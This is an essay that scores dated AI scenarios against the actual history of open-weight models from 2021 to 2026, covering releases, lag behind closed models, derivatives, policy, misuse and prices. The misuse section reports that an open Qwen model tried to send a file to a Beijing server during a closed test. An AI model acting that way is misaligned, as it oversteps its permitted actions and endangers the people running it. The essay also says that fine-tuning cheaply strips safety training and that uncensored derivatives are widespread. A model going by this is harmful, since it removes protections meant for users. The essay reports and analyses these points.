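# Open-weight models in dated AI vignettes, 2021 to 2025, scored against events

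## Dated vignettes, open weights and the method of scoring

A dated vignette is a short future history that assigns developments in artificial intelligence to particular years or months. Among the best known from 2021 to 2025 are Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021), Leopold Aschenbrenner's long essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) and *AI 2027* (2025), which Kokotajlo wrote with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. Most of the stories follow a few leading companies. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, run and modify, usually have a minor role. In reality such models spread quickly, and by July 2025, when Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel published *Beyond the Binary* (2025) at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, they were catching up with closed models within a few months.

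Comparing the stories with that record takes some care, because claims are less explicit in a story than in a forecast, and a story leaves out a great deal.

### Writing one year at a time

Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 taking that history as given, and continued year by year to 2026. His reason was that most authors choose an ending and arrange events to reach it, but real events don't unfold toward a chosen ending. At several points he found his own next step implausible but could think of nothing better, so he moved on.

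*AI 2027* used the same method on a larger scale. Its team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on to an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

AI Impacts, a research group that ran two early vignette-writing workshops, says its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) aims to produce "concrete plausible future histories". Participants draft a story, ask others how realistic it is, and revise it until the objections subside. One purpose is to test whether an abstract view, such as that AI will cause human extinction, has any believable concrete version. The group also says it has no systematic method for choosing an unbiased selection of scenarios. So if eight out of ten stories leave out open-weight models, we can't infer that their writers gave such models a 20% chance of mattering.

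A probability forecast states how likely a single claim is to come true. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten predictions, with percentages attached, about what AI systems would be able to do by the end of the year; one concerns playing Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old. With many such forecasts, a reader can check whether events given an 80% chance happen about four times in five. Other forecasters also assess one claim at a time, but without giving a percentage. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, gives each prediction a named event, a threshold and a deadline, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025.

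A vignette has no percentages, and its claims lean on one another. The relevant law is the conjunction rule, which Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call perhaps the simplest in probability: a combination of events cannot be more probable than any one of them. For a story with details D1, D2 and so on up to Dn, the chance that all of it comes true is

P(D1) × P(D2, given D1) × … × P(Dn, given all the earlier details).

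The year-by-year method also takes earlier years as given, so the probability of the whole story is a product that shrinks quickly as predictions are added. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an early attempt to grade Kokotajlo's story, lists 35 predictions for the years 2022 to 2024. If each had a 90% chance of coming true, given that everything before it had, the chance of all 35 coming true would be 0.9 to the power of 35, or about one in forty, so even an excellent forecaster who writes in this much detail will almost certainly get something wrong.

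The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that extra detail can make a prediction seem more plausible while making it less probable. Readers may therefore trust a vivid vignette too much when it appears and judge it too harshly once the first detail fails.

Kokotajlo expected the world to diverge from his story quickly. In a later interview, Collier's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), he said that he had never been confident in every item, and that stories complement ordinary forecasting rather than replace it. *AI 2027* presents itself as "one of many possible futures", and Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, suggests reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their median dates were somewhat later. They also trust their account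 of 2025 and 2026 more than what comes after, because from 2027 the story depends on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research and so their own improvement. A miss about 2026 should therefore count for more than a miss about a later year.

### What publishing the weights permits

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. They are set during training, which is expensive, and can then be stored in a file. The developer of an open-weight model puts this file online, while the developer of a closed model keeps it private and lets outsiders use the model only through its own or a partner's service.

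Anyone with the file can run the model on their own machines, without an account and without the developer seeing what they do. They can also fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set of data to change its skills or behaviour. A model made by fine-tuning, merging or compressing a published one is a derivative. Distillation is a separate technique in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It needs only those outputs, so it also works on closed models.

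Fine-tuning can also undo safety training. A developer may have taught a model to refuse to help with cyberattacks, but according to Özcan and colleagues, an outsider with the weights can change such behaviour with little cost or effort. Small, apparently harmless rounds of fine-tuning sometimes weaken a model's safeguards by accident, and standard tests often miss the change.

Publishing a model also cannot be undone. The operator of a closed service can patch it, restrict it or switch it off. A developer who discovers a dangerous ability in a published model can issue a warning or a better version, but everyone who copied the old file still has it. Licences offer weak protection. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese users used models from the American company Meta for military purposes, which the licence forbade.

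"Open weights" is a narrower term than "open source". In software, open source traditionally means that the code is public and that anyone may change and redistribute it; in science, the term also covers data and methods. Many developers who call their models open publish the weights but withhold the training data or part of the code. Outsiders can then adapt the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. In the vignettes and their grading, "open source" often means open weights. Scoring is based on access to the weights, which lets outsiders run and alter a model.

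### Open is not the same as Chinese

The other common mistake is to assume that a Chinese model is open. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) says Aschenbrenner was wrong to expect open-source models to fade. As evidence it offers two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max, which it places about three to six months behind the best proprietary models. But Qwen 3.7 Max is proprietary too. Alibaba offered it only through its own cloud service, as The Decoder reported in *Alibaba's latest AI model ran autonomously for 35 hours*. It shows that Chinese companies can compete, which doesn't tell us whether open models faded. The verdict may well be correct, but of the two models only DeepSeek V4 supports it.

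Alibaba then reversed its policy within a single year and published the weights of the next version. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* (2026) describes this as a change of strategy, since the Chinese company had offered its earlier Max models only through its own programming interface and app. Outside China, Meta and the French company Mistral have also published weights.

Jamie Harris's *How did Leo do* (2026), another evaluation of Aschenbrenner's essay, covers open source in a section on the contest between China and the United States. That is understandable, since much of the essay concerns that contest. But a single grade for both topics would not distinguish a writer who foresaw strong open-weight models without considering China from one who foresaw strong Chinese companies but assumed they would guard their weights as closely as anyone else.

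### Five elements and five labels

Existing scorecards start from the text. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* collects whatever a reader could reasonably call a prediction. The *AI 2027 tracker* (2026) follows 53 predictions. The AI Futures Project, the organisation that Kokotajlo founded, went through its own story in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), commenting on the prose passage by passage and converting the numbers into a pace of progress, which came out at roughly 65% of the predicted speed. None of these procedures can register an omission, because an omission leaves no sentence to grade. With open-weight models omission is the usual case, so the list of topics has to come before the reading:

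- Whether strong open-weight models exist in the story. "Strong" means general-purpose and reasonably near the frontier. Some of the ten most downloaded open text models of July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others, by the count of Özcan and colleagues, so the bare existence of an open model proves little.
- How far they lag. Lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability level and an open-weight model matching it. It differs by task: the research group Epoch AI put it at between 5 and 22 months in 2024.
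- Who releases them, with a separate score for China.
- What outside fine-tuners do with them, whether that is building products, removing safeguards or producing propaganda.
- What consequences follow, for prices, security, law or relations between states. Diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developers to many other users, belongs here.

A statement is right if events match it in substance and roughly in date. It is partly right if the direction is correct but the size, date or actor is off by enough to matter, and wrong if events contradict it. A vignette is silent on an element if it neither states nor implies anything about it. A statement is not yet due if the story dates it after December 2026. The *AI 2027 tracker* has a similar category, "Not Yet Testable", for nine of its 53 predictions.

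These labels leave out difficulty. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* includes it, multiplying a correctness score from 0 to 2 by a difficulty score from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go by). Kokotajlo's predictions averaged 1.43 for correctness and 3.37 for the product. The difficulty scores took about an hour and are largely intuitive, so a second person's could differ a good deal. Still, a correct prediction deserves credit only in proportion to what was unknown when it was made. The AI Futures Project, for example, called one of its own correct passages, about the written rules that companies give their models, an easy prediction that was already true at publication.

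### One invented sentence

Suppose a 2023 vignette contained the line "In 2025 a Chinese company publishes the weights of a model one year behind the best American models, and by 2028 the US government has banned such releases."

Özcan and colleagues outline the events of 2025. Early in the year, OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek announced comparable models, OpenAI's closed and DeepSeek's with open weights. Some months later, OpenAI and Anthropic moved ahead with new closed models, and DeepSeek came close again with an update.

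| Element | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strong open-weight models exist | Right | DeepSeek's model was general-purpose and near the frontier |
| Lag | Partly right | The open model trailed, but by months |
| Who releases them | Right; China: right | DeepSeek is a Chinese company |
| Outside fine-tuners | Silent | The line has nothing on them |
| Consequences | Not yet due | The ban belongs to 2028 |

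Small changes in wording change the scores. The third row would drop to partly right if it read "only a Chinese company", because companies elsewhere also published weights. The first row would be wrong if it read "By 2025 nobody publishes weights any more".

The line also has to be split into separate claims before anyone can grade it. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* used an OpenAI model, o3-mini, to extract predictions automatically, and one fault was that it combined several claims into one, for example a model's size, its cost and the length of its training. If the invented line were treated like that, it would get a single verdict of "partly right", which would not record the silence about fine-tuners.

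Forecasts are often vague. Aschenbrenner's claim about open source could mean narrowly that the very best models stay proprietary, which *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* accepts as still true. It could also mean more broadly that open models fall behind and leave American companies with a lasting advantage, which the scorecard grades as wrong. Its rule is to use the meaning a careful reader would have taken in 2024. This is a good rule, but careful readers can disagree, and one commenter objected that the open models were still far behind. When two readings lead to different scores, both scores should be recorded.

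### Guarding against hindsight

Openness looks important from 2026, so choosing it as the topic biases the exercise against anyone who wrote earlier. Two rules reduce this bias.

Omissions are judged only against what was public at the time of writing. Kokotajlo finished his story in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, after DeepSeek had released a model comparable to OpenAI's. An omission that would be forgivable in Kokotajlo's story would therefore need explaining in *AI 2027*.

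A vignette that leaves out open-weight models is not necessarily denying that they will exist. The writer may have lacked space or thought they would not alter the plot, among other possible reasons. But a plot can also imply a claim about them. If a government in a story can obtain a certain capability only by stealing a company's weights, the story implies that no comparable weights are free to download, and events can contradict that. If a story never mentions downloads and nothing in it depends on their absence, it gets no score on this point.

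Kokotajlo said that anyone who faulted his judgment because his story diverged from events should produce their own vignette from 2021, equally detailed and more accurate. This is a fair defence of his skill as a forecaster, since almost nobody could do it, but readers can still check whether a particular sentence came true.

Under the year-by-year method, a vignette's statement about 2026 is conditional on the story's version of 2024 and 2025, and no scoring rule removes this difficulty. If those years went differently, the statement can fail even though the reasoning behind it was good, or come true for reasons its author never had in mind.

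## What happened to open-weight models from 2021 to December 2026

In June 2021, two months before Kokotajlo finished his story, the volunteer collective EleutherAI published GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. OpenAI's closed GPT-3, by then a year old, had 175 billion. Anyone could download GPT-J and build a product on it, but it matched only the smaller versions of GPT-3. Writers that summer knew that outsiders could publish a working model, but they had no open text generator near the frontier to extrapolate from.

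### From GPT-J to Llama 3.1

The next large release came from BigScience, an international research project coordinated by Hugging Face, the company whose website became the main place for sharing open models. In July 2022 BigScience published BLOOM, which had 176 billion parameters, matching the size of GPT-3 about two years after GPT-3's release. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that ran on a home computer with a good graphics card, followed in August and attracted many more users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face downloads from 2020 to 2025 and found that image generators of this type went from under 1% of downloads to 20% within a year.

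In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a link to the model files on the forum 4chan, and Meta could no longer control who had them. LLaMA therefore counts as open from March 2023. In July Meta released its successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download under a licence that allowed most commercial uses.

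Llama 2 was still far behind OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The research firm SemiAnalysis averaged four benchmarks, setting the best result of each period at 100, and gave the largest Llama 2 model a score of 39.9 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 75.7. By its measure, open models closed that gap only in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, and by then OpenAI had released GPT-4o. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which scored 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5.

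A vignette that has strong open-weight language models in 2022 is wrong, though the gap between open and closed image models was much smaller. One that has them in 2023 or early 2024 is at best partly right, and one that has them from December 2024 onward is right.

### Chinese companies take the lead

DeepSeek followed V3 in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which makes it cheaper to run. DeepSeek's licence lets anyone modify the model, sell it and train other models on its outputs.

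Within months, other Chinese companies began releasing more of their work openly. Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and ByteDance and Tencent released eight or nine times as much as before, according to Hugging Face's spring review of the field (Hugging Face, 2026). Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* places the change between February and July 2025 and lists Moonshot among the companies that had kept their work mostly closed until then. Moonshot published Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, in July 2025.

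The date China overtook the United States in open models depends on the measure. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers about 1,500 leading open language models. In blind comparisons by human judges, DeepSeek-V3 put China's best open model ahead of America's in December 2024. China's total downloads passed America's in late July 2025. Alibaba's Qwen family passed Meta's Llama that September, with 325.4 million downloads to 323.7 million, and had nearly twice as many by March 2026. Europe had been the first to lead after ChatGPT appeared, entirely because of two models from Mistral.

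A story written in 2023 that made Meta the main source of open models would have been right for about two years. Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed, and no other American company took Meta's place at the top. Nvidia, the most successful of the newer American publishers, had 30.7 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026, while Qwen had 153.6 million in February 2026 alone.

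American companies continued to release open models, and strong weights came from outside China in every year up to 2026. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. According to Lambert and Brand, the larger gpt-oss model had about 20 times as many downloads six months after release as the tenth most popular model in its size class had at the same age. By spring 2026 OpenAI's few open models had more monthly downloads than all the models Mistral had ever published combined.

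The Chinese models kept growing. DeepSeek V4 appeared in 2026, and on 16 July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which at 2.8 trillion parameters was almost twice the size of V4. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, by the count of scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

Its successor came even closer. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its paid service on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points. Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 each had 53. No model planned for open release had ever ranked so high among the public models available at the time. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model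 weights* (2026) reports that the weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November, so for about twelve days nobody outside Moonshot could download the most capable "open" model.

Estimates of the lag run from two to five months in Hugging Face's autumn study, which 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026) summarises, to eight to ten months on private benchmarks in *How far behind are open models?*

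Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026. On 16 November it launched a new top model, Qwen4-Max, and kept the weights private (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Stan contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, but Qwen3.8-Max was the only Max model that Alibaba had opened. The company promised to publish smaller Qwen4 models, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. Its decision therefore looks more like a return to its earlier practice after one exception than a move away from openness.

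The decision also did not take the strongest Chinese model out of circulation. Alibaba told reporters that Qwen4-Max beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), but the company's own charts were more mixed. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Stan reports scores of 48.5 for Qwen4-Max and 67.2 for Kimi K3.1.

### What outsiders made

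In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J on several years of posts from 4chan's politics board and let the resulting bots post there, where they convincingly imitated the board's abuse. Hugging Face then blocked downloads of the model. It was one person's stunt, but it showed that, less than a year after Kokotajlo wrote about AI propaganda, a hobbyist could use a published model to generate political abuse automatically.

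Stable Diffusion made fine-tuning popular. Thousands of people trained it to produce particular faces, objects and artistic styles, many of them using low-rank adapters, a technique that Hu and colleagues had described in *LoRA* (2021). The fine-tuner freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them, formed by multiplying two narrow matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 8, the fine-tuner trains and shares 65,536 numbers instead of almost 17 million. Longpre and colleagues credit such methods with opening model development to individuals and small groups.

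After the LLaMA leak, people worked on language models with the same energy. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford used an OpenAI model to write 52,000 examples of instructions and good responses, then trained the smallest LLaMA on them, a process that combined distillation and fine-tuning. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions passably and cost less than $600 to make. Within weeks, researchers from several American universities released Vicuna, which they trained on about 70,000 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. They reported that GPT-4, acting as judge, rated Vicuna's answers at roughly 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

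That last figure overstated the models' quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that such models copied ChatGPT's confident style much better than its accuracy, and that they closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks their training examples did not cover. In a vignette, a prediction of many cheap derivatives in 2023 earns credit, but a claim that outsiders had cheaply reproduced the best closed models that year would be wrong.

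The number of derivatives has since grown greatly, mostly through models built on Qwen. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March 2026. Its summer report, which Constellation Research quotes, gave a count of 151,448, 2.6 times the total for all of Meta's models. The report also gave a rate of 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. At that pace, about 22,000 to 26,000 more would have appeared between the end of July and the end of November, which fits the autumn study's figure of more than 170,000.

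Other counts of Qwen derivatives are larger. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, as Fortune (2026) reported in August, and Hugging Face counted over 200,000 in its spring review when it included every model that its uploader had labeled "Qwen". Lambert and Brand are stricter, excluding models with five or fewer downloads and copies that were only converted to another file format. By their count, Qwen's share of new derivatives still rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11%.

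Few of these models are widely used. About half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, and the 200 most popular account for almost half of the total. Many downloads are of models from intermediaries, groups that compress or convert published models so that they run on ordinary machines. In Longpre and colleagues' data, three such groups accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models. Users with no listed affiliation, many of whom do similar work, accounted for 17% of all downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025. The typical outsider in this record repackages models. These counts don't show how many derivatives can do anything that the original could not.

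### Downloads and actual use

Researchers agree that recent Chinese models overtook recent American ones in 2025, but they disagree widely about the size of China's share. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) also looked at 2025 downloads of recently uploaded models.

| Count | What it covers | Chinese share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Models of all kinds created between August 2024 and August 2025 | 17.1% (US: 15.8%) |
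| Hugging Face | The year to March 2026 | 41% |
| Praas and colleagues | Recently uploaded models, 2025 | Over 45% |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 leading language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | About 56% |

Much of the difference probably comes from how each study assigns a model to a country. Longpre and colleagues attribute well over half of recent downloads to unaffiliated users and international groups, which have no country in their table, although many of those users uploaded adaptations of someone else's model. Lambert and Brand leave out such uploads and count by the headquarters of the original developer. A vignette that gives Chinese models "most" open downloads by 2026 is right by one of these counts and not by the others, so it should get both scores.

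Downloads are also a poor guide to use. An automatic test that fetches a model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a bank that fetches it once and serves thousands of employees adds one. This favors small models most. About three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked went to models with under 10 billion parameters, and in 2025 the median downloaded model on Hugging Face had 406 million. Qwen owes its lead to such small models. Among models with over 250 billion parameters, the only size group that can include a model near the frontier, DeepSeek had 47% of downloads.

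Company statements need even more care. In August 2026, Alibaba announced that its open models had been downloaded over 3 billion times in six months. At the monthly rate Lambert and Brand recorded in February, the total would have been under a billion, so either the pace had tripled or Alibaba counts downloads differently.

A better measure is how much text the models process, counted in tokens, which are pieces of text about the length of a short word. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, gave Lambert and Brand its monthly figures for the ten most used open models. Chinese models' share of these tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. Xiaomi went from zero to 27.2% within about a month of releasing a single model.

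These percentages leave out closed models, and OpenRouter's customers are unusual. Longpre and colleagues rejected its data for their own study because they found its user base and selection of models too limited and its figures skewed toward models that are hard to get elsewhere. The same caution applies to a ranking that 龙 reported in mid-2026 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. In that ranking, the six most popular models on OpenRouter were all Chinese, and Claude Opus 4.7 came seventh.

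Comparisons between open and closed models are rarer. According to 龙, open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026 on Vercel, a platform for hosting web applications. Longpre and colleagues cite a broader estimate from 2025 or earlier, in which closed models had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. Together, these figures suggest that open models account for a substantial minority of usage and very little revenue, but one comes from a single platform and the other predates the releases of 2026. Nobody can count private use on companies' own machines, which is one of the main reasons to want the weights.

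Alibaba's change of policy will make counting harder, because "Qwen" now covers both models that anyone can download and models that only Alibaba serves. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of AI in science, classifies such families as mixed unless a paper identifies the exact release.

### What governments did

The United States considered restricting open-weight models but decided against it. In an executive order of October 2023, President Biden asked for advice on models with widely available weights. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, recommended monitoring the risks without limiting publication for the time being. An export rule of January 2025 covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May.

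The White House went further in July 2025, when *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) called for federal support of open-source and open-weight models on the grounds that they help innovation and could become global standards. Under the plan, developers still decide whether to publish their models. Part of the motive was competition with China, since DeepSeek's success had made the lack of a leading American open model embarrassing. A vignette in which Washington discourages open releases during 2025 therefore gets the direction of policy wrong.

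The federal position in 2026 is less clear. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). The accusation is about how those companies train their models, and it is unclear how much it weakened official enthusiasm for open weights in general. Some American companies still supported open models. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Nvidia was expanding its own open models in July because customisable AI sells more chips. In November Hugging Face, an American company, was hosting the weights of Moonshot's newest flagship, so a vignette with an effective American ban on such releases by then would be wrong.

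Chinese rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, treat open and closed models alike. Özcan and colleagues write that they mostly cover content, intellectual property and users' rights, with little on the dangerous abilities of advanced models. Chinese companies could therefore publish weights for three years without any rule aimed at doing so.

That may be ending. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, app or API. It also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports.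 Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

The exemption protects models that people have already downloaded. A new flagship is not public before its release, so its developer could need a licence to publish the weights if the final list covers it. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable, and Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the draft appeared. Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max soon afterwards, but it had also withheld every Max model before Qwen3.8, so the timing is weak evidence that the draft was the cause. A vignette that predicts Chinese state control over open releases by 2026 is at most partly right.

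The EU's code of practice of July 2025, a voluntary guide to its AI Act, recommends the same core safety measures before release for open and closed general-purpose models. Because a developer cannot monitor a published model, the code emphasizes testing, documentation and warnings to users before publication.

### Misuse

The clearest evidence of harm concerns images. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported in *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* that offenders were making such material with openly available image generators, which they ran on their own computers, where no company could intervene. Open weights make this misuse easier than any other, and it began soon after Stable Diffusion appeared.

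The evidence on language models is mostly about supply. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) catalogues models on Hugging Face that have been modified to remove their safeguards. Of these, 57% are based on Western models and 38% on Chinese models. In early 2024, the Chinese share of new ones was 1%. Four fifths of the Chinese group derive from Qwen, apparently because it is popular rather than because people sought out Chinese models. Other accounts copy and repackage the modified files, so removing one upload achieves little. Anyone who wants a model without refusals can find one, but we can't tell from the catalogue what people do with these models, and many may only want fiction or frank answers.

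In July 2023 the security firm SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot for writing fraudulent emails that was for sale on a criminal forum. Its seller said it was based on GPT-J, an open-weight model. Two years later, Özcan and colleagues knew of no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they warned against treating that as proof of safety.

By late 2026 attackers were using open models on a noticeable scale. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The centre found that their methods were not new, but that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. It said good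 security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

This is the strongest official evidence linking open weights to cyberattacks, but it doesn't show how much they contributed, because the centre did not say how many attackers used open models and how many bought stolen access. If cheap open models vanished, some attackers would presumably switch to stolen access. Vignettes in which open models contribute to more hacking by 2026 are right, though any that predict a catastrophe caused by open models are wrong so far.

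Developers have started to limit models' hacking skills before release. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the gain over that model. Alibaba took a similar step with Qwen4-Max, although it kept that model's weights private.

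Open-weight models can also put the people who download them at risk. In October 2026 the Canadian company Cohere said that the open Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a closed environment. Stan mentions the case but does not give a cause. Because the weights were open, another company could at least run the model in isolation and watch what it did.

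### Benefits

Few benefits of open-weight models have been measured, even though the models have hundreds of thousands of derivatives. Özcan and colleagues found little research on the economic effects of advanced open-weight models and had to reason from neighbouring fields. They cite a 2024 study in which open-source software adds about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run. Ordinary software differs too much from AI models for that figure to apply to them, and a vignette that forecast a specific economic gain from open weights could not be scored on present evidence.

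Open weights have some benefits that are easy to see but hard to measure. A hospital or ministry can adapt a model to its own records without sending them abroad. South Korea chose five companies in 2025 to build competitive domestic models, and in February 2026 three Korean models were trending on Hugging Face at the same time. Security teams also benefit. After American models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the company used a Chinese model to investigate, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026). This single incident does not establish that a closed model would have done worse.

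Price is the benefit supported by the most figures. According to 凤凰网's summary of Hugging Face's autumn study, leading open models cost about a tenth as much as their closed rivals in some uses. The Chinese open model GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5 in one web-design test, at a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5. 龙 describes companies that send routine work to cheap models, many of them Chinese, and keep the expensive closed ones for difficult reasoning and important code.

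But openness may explain less of the saving than it seems to. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, costs $10 per million output tokens on Moonshot's own service, the same as OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol. Qwen4-Max, which is also closed, costs $4.50.

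## "What 2026 looks like" (August 2021)

Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like* on the forum LessWrong on 6 August 2021, while he worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. In the five years it covers, nobody publishes a model's weights or decides against doing so, and no government debates the matter. But Kokotajlo describes who owns the large models, who adapts them, and what smaller organisations must accept to use one.

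### The owners of 2022 and 2023

In the story's 2022, OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have models about the size of GPT-3, trained on images and video as well as text. The companies fine-tune them to answer questions or make conversation, and people pay to talk to the resulting chatbots.

Facebook, later renamed Meta, was the main publisher of strong open language models for about two years from 2023. Kokotajlo put it in the right group but didn't describe it as behaving differently from OpenAI. He had little reason to in August 2021, eighteen months before Meta's first LLaMA models.

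By 2023 the largest models in the story have about half a trillion parameters, take a year to train and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Investors put a lot of money into startups that build apps on them. Kokotajlo doesn't explain how the startups get access, but the models' owners earn back their training costs within a year or so, which suggests that they sell access as a service, as OpenAI already did with GPT-3. The story has no free model of similar quality, which would have threatened that revenue.

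### Who fine-tunes in 2024

No company trains anything substantially bigger in the story's 2024. They spend their money on fine-tuning and distilling the models they already have.

Both techniques became central to the history of open weights, though mostly through their use by people other than the models' developers. In the story, a company distills its own models, presumably to make them cheaper to run. By 2023, outsiders such as Alpaca's makers were distilling closed models, and by 2026 American security agencies were accusing Chinese companies of doing so on an industrial scale. Kokotajlo mentioned distillation but did not foresee that it would help developers who were behind catch up.

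In the story, outsiders also do some of the fine-tuning. Russia and others use language models to produce more propaganda for less money. Publishers train a model on their own data to write alternative headlines and opening paragraphs, then test which versions hold readers' attention. Some propagandists reward a model for shifting opinion, which they measure with random polling. Political campaigns do this heavily before the 2024 election. The Chinese government pursues similar methods more enthusiastically.

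These passages come closest to showing outsiders in control of a model, but they leave open how the outsiders got it. A propagandist could download a published model and train it further, pay a model's owner to fine-tune it, or use a model built by their own government. Only the download involves open weights. An owner who sells fine-tuning can watch for abuse and close the account, but the story's propagandists never run into this obstacle. That would be easier to explain if they held the weights, though Kokotajlo doesn't say that they do.

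Events only partly matched Kokotajlo's forecast about propaganda. Yannic Kilcher's 4chan bots fit the story, but Kokotajlo told Collier in their interview that he had "basically missed" because much less propaganda appeared than he had feared. He added, however, that the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to as large as he had predicted, since the people who know how well bot farms work don't publish their results.

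### A hundredfold fall in cost

The number with the most bearing on openness comes in the story's 2025. Better algorithms and better-chosen data have cut the computation needed to train a giant model to a tenth of what it was in 2020, and computation itself costs a tenth as much:

$1,000,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 = $10,000,000

"What 2026 looks like" assumes that training costs fall 100-fold between 2020 and 2025, so a run that would have cost a billion dollars in 2020 costs ten million in 2025. If the fall is steady, costs shrink by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Kokotajlo took the trend from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, but assumed that progress would be about 50% faster than she expected and that companies would be willing to spend a bit less.

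Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's forecast with what happened. She came close on spending and the price of computation, but she expected algorithmic efficiency to grow by 30% a year, and it grew by 200%, tripling each year. Kokotajlo's tenfold gain falls between her forecast and the actual improvement.

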